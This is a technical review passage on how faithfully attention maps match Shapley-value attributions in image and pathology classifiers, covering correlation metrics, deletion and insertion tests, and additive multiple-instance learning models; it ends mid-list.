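Rank correlation compares the order in which two maps place all the parts of an image. Spearman's version uses the difference $d_i$ between a part's ranks on the two maps. For $n$ parts without ties, it is

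$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's version, $\tau$, is the share of all pairs of parts that both maps put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.2 means the maps put 60% of the pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both versions run from −1 to 1.

Top-k overlap is the share of the highest-scoring parts, such as the top 20%, that the two maps have in common. Two unrelated maps would share 20% of their top 20% on average. Some studies instead report intersection over union (IoU), the number of parts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. IoU gives lower figures. For example, two sets of ten patches with five in common have an overlap of 50% but an IoU of 5/15, or 0.33.

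Sign agreement is the share of parts that have the same sign on both maps. It only works with a signed attention-based map, such as BiCAM. For ordinary attention, the nearest equivalent is the share of the most attended parts that have positive Shapley values.

In this invented example with ten patches, the measures give very different verdicts:

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
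|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Shapley value | −6 | −5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with absolute Shapley values | −0.02 |
| Spearman correlation with signed Shapley values | −1.00 |
| Overlap of the top 20% by absolute size | 100% |
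| Share of the two most attended patches with positive values | 0% |

The two patches with the most attention are also the two that affect the score most, but both lower it. The correlation with absolute values doesn't reflect this match because it weights the order of the eight weak patches as heavily as the order of the two strong ones. Kendall's $\tau$ for the same absolute values is −0.24, so even the two rank correlations differ. In a photograph that is mostly background, the order of patches with almost no effect can determine much of the result.

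### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers first tested attention against other importance scores in models that read text. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word, with an attention step on top. They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient multiplied by the input, and with the change in the output when they left the word out. The correlations were weak. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call this objection the argument from consistency. Jain and Wallace also argued that different attention weights could lead to the same prediction, so no one set of weights could be the explanation.

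Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one defines explanation, and that alternative weights are a fair test only if a trained model could produce them. When they trained models to produce such weights, these did worse than the original weights in a simple diagnostic test. This result answered the argument about alternative weights more than the one about weak correlations, since it did not strengthen those correlations.

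Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeated the correlation test with newer methods, including two fast approximations of Shapley values. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, while Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. They used five datasets and explained 500 texts for each of three separately trained copies of a model. For DistilBERT, a small transformer, they used attention rollout. The mean values of Kendall's $\tau$ were:

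| Dataset | Rollout and Grad-SHAP | Rollout and Deep-SHAP | Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 (review sentences) | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Quora (question pairs) | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Attention agreed only weakly with either SHAP variant. On every dataset, Deep-SHAP agreed more with attention rollout than with Grad-SHAP, although the two SHAP variants are supposed to estimate the same quantity. At least one of them must therefore be a poor estimate, so attention's weak agreement with them does not show how well it would agree with accurate Shapley values.

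The LSTM results are harder to explain this way. On the two film-review datasets, the SHAP variants agreed well with each other (0.70 and 0.81), but their agreement with attention was only 0.11 to 0.23. Some of that gap may arise because the LSTM's attention weights apply to internal states that already combine several words, while the SHAP values apply to single words.

Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods. They found that explanations can look alike and still have low correlations. In one sentence from a film review, nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average $\tau$ across methods was 0.01. They recommended having people check whether explanations fit human intuition, but that tests how plausible an explanation is rather than how faithful it is to the model.

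Other attribution methods also disagree with each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) examines this for tabular data, text and images. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 0.4 between attention and Shapley values would therefore not be unusually low.

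### Comparisons on images

Researchers have used sampled Shapley values as a reference for testing other maps of image models. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that passes a class's logit backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each step. The method treats attention weights as fixed and passes these shares through the value vectors, so the map reflects both what each token contains and how much attention it receives.

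They compared this and four other methods with Shapley values for image segments. They used 50 images and estimated each Shapley value from 64 random orders. The Spearman correlations for three vision transformers were:

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
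| Saliency | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |

Grad-CAM combines a late layer's feature maps using gradients for the chosen class. Saliency uses the size of the gradient at each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The 95% intervals are about ±0.06. Nishankar and colleagues treat only the large gap between HiLRP and Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 as clear evidence that one method agrees better than the other.

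None of the five methods produces a plain attention map. Rollout needs a class token and attention weights that link all the patches, which these three models lack. HiLRP comes closest, since it uses the attention weights along with value vectors and later layers. Its correlations of 0.42 to 0.53 show moderate agreement, but they do not show how closely attention alone would agree.

These correlations also compare only how the segments are ranked. In a separate test, HiLRP's pixel scores for PVT-v2 and EfficientViT-B2 added up to only 38% and 35% of the logit. A map can therefore rank segments much as Shapley values do without giving each segment the right amount of credit.

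An overlapping team tested both an attention map and a SHAP variant on the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, but did not correlate the two. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared rollout and GradientSHAP, among other methods, on 1,000 photographs:

| | Rollout | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration (0 means perfectly even) | 0.126 | 0.660 |
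| Sensitivity to small changes in the image | 0.090 | 1.420 |
| Highest point inside the object's box | 64% | 70% |

The rollout maps were stable but nearly flat, while the GradientSHAP maps were concentrated and changed easily. Part of the difference in concentration comes from resolution, because rollout scores patches and GradientSHAP scores pixels. Maps that differ this much in concentration could still rank the patches similarly, so these figures cannot replace a direct correlation between the two maps.

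Few studies correlate attention itself with Shapley values in an image classifier, even among work from 2025 and 2026, but several make similar comparisons. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on images of blood smears. Grad-CAM and SHAP had an IoU of 0.57 and a Spearman correlation of 0.51. The figures for LIME and SHAP were 0.54 and 0.48. Grad-CAM matched the regions that people had marked as parasites more closely than it matched SHAP, with IoUs of 0.79 and 0.73 for the two species. So a map can match the marked regions well but agree only moderately with SHAP.

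*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) tried attention maps as a less compute-intensive replacement for removing tokens and measuring the effect. It advises against substituting them directly, partly because unusual background tokens dominate the attention maps of several modern models.

Outside image classification, Eggen and colleagues found weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention weights and the Shapley interaction values of pairs of words in a preliminary analysis of a few sentences. They found stronger correlations across more layers and heads when they instead used the gradients of the output with respect to the attention weights.

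*Ring-based Spatial Transformer* (2026) reports a sharper disagreement in a model that predicts pedestrian flow from the surrounding buildings. Attention ranked the zone within 100 metres as the most important, but that zone's features contributed little according to SHAP. The cause of the disagreement remains unclear.

### When the rankings should match

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* found a partial overlap between rollout and SHAP rankings in biomedical data. It also gives a simplified model that helps show what agreement would require. Suppose the output is a linear function of the inputs after a fixed rollout table $R$ has mixed them:

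$$g(x) = \sum_j \gamma_j x_j, \qquad \gamma_j = \sum_i \beta_i R_{ij}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the effect of mixed token $i$ on the output, and each token is a single number. If the replacement for input $j$ is $b_j$, its Shapley value is $\gamma_j(x_j - b_j)$. When only the class token affects the output, this becomes

$$\phi_j = \beta_{\text{cls}}\, R_{\text{cls},j}\,(x_j - b_j)$$

The rollout value $R_{\text{cls},j}$ is only one of three factors. The two rankings are certain to match if $\beta_{\text{cls}}$ is positive and every input exceeds its replacement by the same amount. If the differences vary, the order can change, and if some inputs are below their replacements, the signs differ too. The model also assumes that $R$ is the same for every input, whereas real attention changes with the input, so the paper does not treat the model as an explanation of the overlap it found.

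### Agreement that comes from position or smoothness

Two maps can agree just because both have high values in the middle of the image. In the photographs used in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the box around the object covered 59% of the image on average. A randomly placed point fell inside the box 61% of the time, only slightly less than rollout's 64%.

In the *HiLRP* study, a fixed bright spot in the centre, which did not depend on the image, beat every real method on two measures of overlap with the object. Those measures compare maps with objects, but a shared tendency to highlight the centre can also raise the correlation between two maps. If that tendency accounts for half of the variance in each map and the other halves are unrelated, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the maps will be about 0.5, even though they share nothing specific to the image.

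Segment size can inflate the measured agreement in a similar way. If researchers sum a map's pixel scores within each segment, large segments tend to get high totals. Removing a large segment also tends to change the model's output more, which can give it a larger Shapley value. Even a map with the same positive score at every pixel could then correlate with the Shapley values. Averaging the scores within each segment avoids this.

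*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) suggests that Grad-CAM maps may be more consistent than LIME maps partly because they come from coarse feature maps, which spread similar values over large areas. Smoothing removes fine-grained noise, so it can raise the correlation between maps that share a broad pattern. It also makes large correlations between unrelated maps more common, because neighbouring pixels are no longer independent.

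Two unrelated rankings of $n$ independent values typically have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ in size by chance. That is 0.14 for a 7 × 7 grid, 0.07 for 196 patches and 0.004 for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. If software enlarges a 7 × 7 map to full size, a correlation of 0.2 looks about 45 times as large as the typical chance value when $n$ is the number of pixels, but it is only 1.4 times as large when $n$ is the original 49 values.

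### Disagreement that comes from the measurement

Differences in resolution can lower agreement. A pixel-level SHAP map can vary widely across a patch's 256 pixels, while the attention map has only one weight for the patch. Similarly, a segment can contain patches with high and low attention. Calculating both maps over the same units from the start avoids this mismatch.

Sampling noise in the Shapley estimates also lowers the correlation. If $r$ is the correlation between two independent estimates of the same Shapley map, an attention map that matched the true values would correlate with either estimate at only about $\sqrt{r}$. With $r = 0.5$, that limit is 0.71, so an attention map that correlated with an estimate at 0.5 would correlate with the exact values at about 0.7. Nishankar and colleagues want to repeat their Shapley test with larger samples and with segments that follow objects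 more closely.

The choice between signed and absolute Shapley values also matters, as the earlier four-patch example showed. *Does Explainability Transfer?* converted all its maps to absolute values before scoring them.

Rank correlation can also be unstable for nearly flat maps, because tiny differences determine the order of the patches. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures flatness with normalised entropy $H$, which is 1 for perfectly even attention and 0 for a single peak, and treats $196^H$ as the effective number of attended patches. An $H$ of 0.9 corresponds to about 116 of 196 patches, and the order of many of those patches may mean little.

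### Controls for a correlation

Interpreting a correlation between two maps requires knowing how much agreement position and smoothness alone would produce. One control pairs the attention map of one image with the Shapley map of another, keeping the same model and units. This is better than shuffling the patches, which destroys both position and smoothness. If matching pairs correlate at 0.45 and mismatched pairs at 0.30, most of the apparent agreement does not depend on the particular image. A map with a fixed central spot can serve as a second control.

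Researchers also need an upper limit on the agreement they can expect, which they can get by estimating the Shapley values twice with independent samples and comparing the results. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* uses a similar limit when it compares model attention with where people look. In one of its tasks, the average correlation between two people's gaze maps was 0.272. A model with a correlation of 0.20, which looks low by itself, would reach about 73% of that limit on the paper's scale.

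## Which map predicts what happens when parts are removed

A correlation between two maps cannot show which describes the model better. Deletion and insertion tests check each map against the model's behaviour. Researchers remove or add parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and record how the model's score changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both tests in 2018.

### How the tests work

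A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the patches from highest to lowest on the map.
2. Record the model's probability for the chosen class on the full image.
3. Remove the patches in ranked order, recording the probability after each step, until none are left.
4. Plot the probabilities against the share of patches removed and calculate the area under the curve.

A low area is better because it means removing the top-ranked patches quickly lowered the probability. An insertion test starts with every patch missing and adds them in the same order, so a high area is better. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on these two measures. For such a method, a good score shows that the training worked but is not independent evidence of faithfulness.

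Suppose an image has four patches. Patches A and B each show a tumour, and either one is enough for a "malignant" probability of 0.9. Without both, the probability is 0.1. Patches C and D have no effect. Two maps that rank the patches differently get these results:

| Ranking | Test | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | deletion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
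| A, C, D, B | deletion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| A, B, C, D | insertion | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| A, C, D, B | insertion | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

The map that highlights both tumours performs better on the deletion test. The insertion test does not distinguish between the maps, because patch A alone restores the full probability.

Both tests use only the order of the patches, not the size of the differences between their values. They also put attention at a disadvantage when a strongly attended patch lowers the score. Removing patches in order of attention takes that patch out early, which raises the probability, while removing them in order of signed Shapley value leaves it until near the end. Attention can therefore do badly because it has no sign, even if the most attended patches affect the output most.

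### ViT Shapley against attention

Covert and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 photographs from ImageNette, which has ten classes, and 1,000 X-rays of bones and joints from MURA, all of them abnormal. They removed patches by masking tokens and used the classifier they had trained to handle partial images.

| | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
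| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| Removing each patch once | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

A random order gets almost the same area on both tests because adding patches at random is the reverse of removing them at random. The high random scores on ImageNette mean that the classifier stays confident until most of the image is gone, so even a perfect insertion score would be only 0.049 above random.

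In the deletion test, last-layer attention improved on a random order by 61% as much as ViT Shapley did for ImageNette and 47% as much for MURA. The figures for rollout were 27% and 29%, respectively. Attention therefore contained information about which patches mattered, but much less than the Shapley estimates did. In the insertion test, rollout did worse than a random order for ImageNette and about as well as one for MURA.

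RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with the tests, shows the model thousands of randomly masked copies of an image. A part gets a high value if the class probability tends to be high when the part is visible. If every part has an independent 50% chance of being visible, RISE ranks the parts by their average effect when added to a random set of the others. It therefore resembles a Shapley attribution, except that most of its masks show about half of the image, while the Shapley formula weights all subset sizes equally.

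The gap was wider for classes other than the true one, and attention has no separate map for these classes. Adding patches in ViT Shapley's order gave an average area of 0.093 for them, compared with 0.023 for RISE and 0.005 for a random order.

Covert and colleagues also measured how well the summed values of removed patches correlated with the change in the output, using subsets of all sizes. On this measure, ViT Shapley's lead on ImageNette almost disappeared. It scored 0.711, compared with 0.704 for rollout, 0.703 for SmoothGrad and 0.694 for last-layer attention, even though SmoothGrad's deletion result was barely better than random. The likely reason is that removing more patches increases the sum of any all-positive map and usually lowers the probability, so even a map with the same value everywhere could do well. This would also explain why most methods scored about −0.68 for the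 other classes, whose probabilities tend to rise as the image disappears. When the researchers compared only subsets of the same size, which avoids this problem, ViT Shapley did best overall.

### Tumour cells in lymph nodes

Rahnfeld, Naouar and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*, used CAMELYON16, a set of 399 microscope slides of lymph nodes from people with breast cancer. The slides are so large that the vision transformer classifies them one tile at a time. Averaged by slide, the results were:

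| | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.974 | 0.187 |
| RISE | 0.983 | 0.229 |
| Rollout | 0.856 | 0.441 |
| Rollout without skip connections | 0.817 | 0.530 |
| Random order | 0.774 | 0.769 |

ViT Shapley did best on deletion and RISE did best on insertion, with rollout well behind on both. Shapley weighting was not clearly better than RISE's simpler average, but ViT Shapley ran much faster. On a typical slide, with 283 tumour tiles, it took about 14 seconds and RISE took about 16 minutes, though ViT Shapley's explainer first had to be trained for about three days.

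A pathologist also examined the maps. Rollout highlighted some tumour cells but also uninformative areas, including empty background. RISE and ViT Shapley mostly highlighted areas full of tumour cells, and ViT Shapley put less weight on the background. Including skip connections in rollout strengthened its false highlights but improved both of its test scores, so a map can look worse to an expert and still predict the model's behaviour better. The pathologist's view is limited evidence of faithfulness because only 48% of the classifier's positive predictions were correct.

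### Where rollout does better

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports much better results for rollout on wafer maps, which show the working and defective chips on a disc of silicon. The study applied rollout to a small vision transformer trained to recognise defect patterns, and Grad-CAM to three other models. Rollout averaged a deletion score of 0.211, while the Grad-CAM scores ranged from 0.432 to 0.525.

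That comparison changes the model as well as the explanation. The study also applied several methods to the same kind of transformer, both on the wafers and on MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured goods with and without defects:

| Deletion score for the transformer | Wafers | MVTec |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
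| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | not reported |
| Random order | 0.480 | not reported |

The wafer scores for RISE and the random order come from only one of the three trained copies, for which rollout scored 0.221. RISE beat rollout on both datasets, so even on the wafers, where rollout did well, it left much of the model's behaviour unexplained. RISE's lead on MVTec was sensitive to the grid used to make its masks. The grid was 8 × 8, and when finer grids were tested on 50 images, RISE's score worsened to 0.989 and 0.914.

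The study used the wafer results to estimate what made rollout do so well. Switching from Grad-CAM to last-layer attention improved the transformer's score by 0.125, and combining all the layers improved it by another 0.156. These gains equal about 42% and 52% of the roughly 0.30 gap between rollout and Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks. The study attributes the first gain to "readout", meaning that attention maps use the weights the model uses to move information, and the second to rollout's depth. The split is only a rough guide because it depends on the order of the changes.

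Covert and colleagues found that last-layer attention did better than rollout on both datasets, so combining attention across layers did not always help. The reason for the reversal is unclear because the models differed in size and training, and the removal methods also differed.

Rollout's success on the wafers also depended on replacing pixels with zero, the value of the empty background. With blurring instead, rollout's score worsened from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on a convolutional network scored best, at 0.559. Blurring a compact cluster of defective chips can leave enough of it visible for the model to recognise, which penalises a map that correctly finds the cluster.

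On MVTec, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four models' standard methods but overlapped most with the marked defects (an IoU of 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other three models). The transformer attended to the defects, but ranking pixels by attention did not reliably identify the ones its prediction depended on.

### A benchmark that could not separate the methods

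In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight models, including convolutional networks and several kinds of transformer. In one test, they replaced 20 random sets of 224 pixels in each image and correlated the sets' total attributions with the resulting changes in output. They did not use deletion or insertion curves.

The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods. The experiment was too weak to detect much, partly because each set covered less than 0.5% of the image, so removing it may hardly affect the output. The correlations also had a spread of 0.22 to 0.25 between images, close to the 0.23 expected from unrelated numbers with 20 sets.

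In a second test, the researchers removed pixels 448 at a time and correlated their attributions with the resulting changes. On ViT-B/16, the only model for which rollout was possible, rollout scored lowest of the 13 methods, at −0.120. GradientSHAP scored 0.025, and RISE scored highest, at 0.089. This agrees with the other evidence against rollout, but all three correlations are small. Because the researchers used absolute values in both tests, correctly identifying negative contributions could not raise GradientSHAP's score in either.

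### How much the tests favour removal

Shapley methods and deletion tests both measure what happens when parts of an image are missing. Rahnfeld and colleagues warn that the tests therefore favour removal-based methods over other methods. The overlap was especially close in Covert and colleagues' experiments, because the same classifier provided both the value function for ViT Shapley and the probabilities for the tests.

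Two of their results suggest that this overlap does not fully explain ViT Shapley's lead. First, ViT Shapley also did best when they measured accuracy with a separate model trained on partial images. Second, removing each patch once, the simplest removal-based method, did worse than last-layer attention on both deletion tests, so using removal was not enough to beat attention. Shapley values also account for what happens when other patches are already missing, as they are through most of a deletion test.

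In a retraining test based on ROAR, by contrast, removing the patches that several other methods ranked highest reduced accuracy more than removing ViT Shapley's top patches. Covert and colleagues traced this to the positions of the missing patches, which could reveal an object's shape even with the object gone. When they retrained models without position information, removing ViT Shapley's top patches reduced accuracy fastest for small numbers of patches.

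Shapley maps also have the advantage of targeting one class. Poolpol and colleagues tested how much this matters in a breast MRI study that did not include a Shapley method. With attention masking, the deletion scores (lower is better) were 0.407 for last-layer attention, 0.413 for rollout and 0.336 for rollout weighted by class gradients. They then removed the class information from the gradient-weighted map by using absolute gradients and averaging the maps for all three classes. Its score worsened to 0.409, close to the scores of the other two maps.

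In that model, nearly all of the gradient-weighted map's advantage came from class information. The published comparisons of ViT Shapley with attention lack a similar control. Some of the gap between them may therefore arise because attention is not specific to a class, rather than because it highlights the wrong regions.

### Dependence on the replacement

Poolpol and colleagues also repeated the deletion test with different ways of removing patches. When they blacked out patches, a random deletion order scored 0.355, and the six methods they compared scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When they used attention masking, the random order scored 0.512 and the six methods scored between 0.336 and 0.447.

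The black patches apparently disrupted the model so much that the order of removal hardly mattered. A model that gave the same three probabilities to every damaged scan would average one-third over the classes, close to the reported scores. Some rankings also changed with the method of removal. Gradient-weighted rollout came first with black patches, Grad-CAM came first with white ones, and the two tied with attention masking.

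*Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested a vision transformer with nine replacements for the removed parts and 6,000 explanations. It concluded that deletion rankings depended too much on the replacement to be reliable. Insertion rankings were slightly more stable, but less stable than they were for a convolutional network.

Covert and colleagues compared ViT Shapley with attention by masking tokens in a classifier trained on partial images. This avoids most of the disruption from unnatural pixels, so their results are more informative than a test with black squares on an ordinary classifier. The results still describe the model's response to only one kind of removal, and the ranking could differ for another.

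### Removing one group at a time

A deletion test removes the low-ranked patches only after most of the image is already missing, so it gives little information about what those patches do in the full image. To address this, Wu and colleagues proposed SaCo, a measure that ranks the pixels, divides them into ten equal groups and replaces each group separately with the image's average colour.

Let $s_i$ be the total map value of group $i$ and $d_i$ the drop in probability when only that group is missing. With the groups in order from highest to lowest, the score is

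$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_i \geq d_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pair of groups raises the map's score if the higher-ranked group has at least as much effect, and pairs with larger differences on the map count more. For example, removing three groups with map values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 might cause drops of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The first two groups are in the wrong order, which subtracts 0.3, while the other two pairs add 0.5 and 0.2. The score is 0.4 out of a possible 1, and random maps should average 0.

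On ImageNet photographs, with results averaged over three vision transformers, the attention-based maps scored:

| | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.184 | 0.378 |
| All layers | 0.245 | 0.456 |

Gradients improved the score more than combining layers did. Plain attention was better than chance but predicted the effects of removal only weakly. Wu and colleagues did not test a Shapley method, so their SaCo results don't show whether one would do better.

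Older measures, including deletion curves, sometimes gave random maps scores as high as those of established methods. In one photograph, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the probability by more than 0.9, whether a random map or either of two real maps ranked the pixels. The random maps scattered the missing pixels over the image, which probably damaged many patches at once. Covert and colleagues removed whole patches and found a clear gap between the results for random maps and those for most attention maps.

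SaCo can also give misleading scores when evidence is redundant. In the earlier example with two tumours, removing any single patch leaves the probability at 0.9. SaCo counts ties in the map's favour, so if each patch formed its own group, a map that ranked the two irrelevant patches highest would get a perfect score. A deletion test would give this map a worse score because the test eventually removes both tumours.

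Redundancy can also make a deletion curve misleading. Rahnfeld and colleagues point out that a classifier may rely on one tumour cell and then use another when the first is removed. The curve then stays high even though the map correctly identified the first cell.

### Tasks with known relevant inputs

Researchers do not know in advance which parts of an ordinary photograph a model needs. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used small logic puzzles instead. The models had to learn rules such as "A and B" or "exactly one of A and B", while other inputs never affected the correct answer. They analysed small transformers and convolutional networks that had reached 100% accuracy.

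A method failed on an example if it ranked any necessary input below an irrelevant one. Averaged over the classes, the failure rates were 48% for attention, 45% for KernelSHAP and 52% for SHAP-IQ, which estimates Shapley interactions. Even the best method, integrated gradients, failed in 26% of cases. Attention and the Shapley methods were therefore about equally unreliable on this test, whereas the image tests favoured ViT Shapley.

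This is consistent with the rule that a player with no effect has a Shapley value of zero. The estimates can contain sampling error, and a network that always gives the right answer can still change its confidence slightly in response to an irrelevant input. A necessary input can also have a negative Shapley value. For KernelSHAP, Schwenke and Atzmueller set negative values to zero because that worked best on this measure.

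They also masked every input ranked at or below the highest-ranked irrelevant one and trained new models on what remained. These models were often more accurate than the visible inputs could logically explain, by an average of 29 percentage points for attention and 39 for KernelSHAP. The new models could apparently use the pattern of masked inputs as a clue, much as the positions of missing patches had revealed the shapes of objects in Covert and colleagues' retraining test.

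"Exactly one" rules were especially hard for all the methods, because the effect of one input depends on the others. Schwenke and Atzmueller expect such rules to be rare in images, where different combinations of features can each support a class. The methods may therefore fail less often on photographs and scans than they did in these tests.

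## Attention and signed contributions in pathology slides

Pathology slides allow a similar check on real images, because pathologists can mark where the tumour is. A digitised slide can contain billions of pixels, so software cuts it into patches. The three datasets in *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) averaged between 795 and 1,462 patches per slide. The slide usually has only one label, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", and the model has to learn which patches matter. Researchers call this multiple-instance learning, or MIL.

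The classic multiple instance learning (MIL) model uses the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues. Researchers routinely colour the slide by attention weight and present the result as a map of the tissue that led to the diagnosis. The model processes each patch separately before pooling, whereas a vision transformer passes information between patches. Any mismatch between attention and contribution must therefore arise in the pooling and classification steps.

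### A model with signed patch scores

Javed and colleagues list four problems with reading attention as contribution. A patch may get a high weight because the classifier needs it for contrast, as with normal tissue in a malignant slide. The weight leaves out interactions, such as two tumour patches that are convincing only together. It also does not show which class the patch affects, or whether the patch raises or lowers a score. In their example, a model may attend strongly to benign tissue that resembles cancer because it is evidence against cancer, but the heatmap colours it just like a tumour.

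These objections follow from the model's design rather than from an experiment. Javed and colleagues' solution was to change the design. If $a_i$ is a patch's attention weight, $h_i$ its features and $\psi$ the classifier, the two versions are:

$$\text{standard: } \psi\Bigl(\sum_i a_i h_i\Bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{additive: } \sum_i \psi(a_i h_i)$$

The additive model scores each patch for every class and sums the scores to get the logits, so each patch has an exact signed contribution to each class. This design removes interactions between patches from the classifier instead of measuring them. Suppose a classifier adds 4 points only when the total for some tumour feature exceeds 1, and two patches supply 0.6 each. The standard version adds the points because it receives the total of 1.2, while the additive version adds nothing because it scores each patch separately and neither exceeds 1.

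Javed and colleagues also state that a patch's contribution is proportional to its Shapley value. This holds if the other patches keep their attention weights when one is missing. If the softmax recalculates the weights, the contribution and the Shapley value can differ even in sign. In the earlier pooling example, a patch with a positive score of its own could have a negative Shapley value.

The additive design seems to lose little accuracy on ordinary slides. Javed and colleagues found that additive models matched or beat the standard model. For tumour detection, Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning*, reported scores of 0.96 for additive models and 0.97 for the standard one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also noticed that the original additive model concentrated its attention on fewer patches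 because of the activation function in its attention layer, so an attention map can change with a design detail unrelated to the tissue.

### Bright regions in tumour-free slides

*DTFD-MIL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gets signed patch scores from a standard model without redesigning it. The method multiplies each patch's attention-weighted features by the gradients of a class's logit, adds up the results, and applies a softmax over the classes to get a tumour probability for the patch. If the classifier is linear, the sum for each class equals the additive contribution $a_i s_i$ from the earlier pooling example.

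They compared the two kinds of map on parts of five slides from CAMELYON16, the lymph-node dataset. In tumour-free slides, the attention maps always had bright regions that looked like false alarms. The patch probabilities correctly marked most of these regions as negative.

The comparison is only visual, and the way the maps are drawn exaggerates the contrast. The maps use min-max scaling within each slide, which guarantees a bright spot even when there is no tumour. They also omit patches with probabilities near 0.5. Patches with very little attention are usually in that group, because their sums for both classes are close to zero.

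Another experiment in the same paper gives attention more credit. Zhang and colleagues split each slide's patches into random groups, used one model to choose a patch from each group, and trained a second model on the chosen patches. The second model's classification scores depended on how they chose the patches:

| Patches chosen from each group | CAMELYON16 | Lung cancer slides |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tumour probability | 0.907 | 0.919 |
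| Highest attention | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| Highest and lowest tumour probability | 0.941 | 0.961 |

The most attended patch was more useful than the patch most likely to show the positive class. Adding the least likely patch to the most likely one closed the gap, which suggests that evidence against the positive class also helps the classifier.

### Checking maps against known evidence

Methods that work on any MIL model were already an alternative to attention maps. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early et al., 2022) compared several new methods of this kind with models designed to be interpretable. Across several datasets, the new methods were up to 30% more accurate at identifying the important parts of the input. The paper also examined whether the methods could detect interactions between parts.

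Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues say in *xMIL* (2024) that a patch's explanation score should take account of the other patches, separate positive from negative evidence, and rank patches by the strength of their evidence. Their method passes the slide's score backwards through the model and divides it among the patches. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier explanation methods, and that faithfulness improved most on difficult biomarker tasks, in which a model predicts a molecular feature of the tumour from its appearance.

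Classic attention meets neither of the first two requirements. It has no sign, and each patch's raw attention score depends on that patch alone. Other patches can change two patches' shares of the attention, but not which of the two ranks higher.

Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, measured the consequences using sets of handwritten digits in place of slides. The rules of each task determine which digits support a set's label and which count against it:

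- **Four Bags** has four classes: sets with an 8, sets with a 9, sets with both, and sets with neither.
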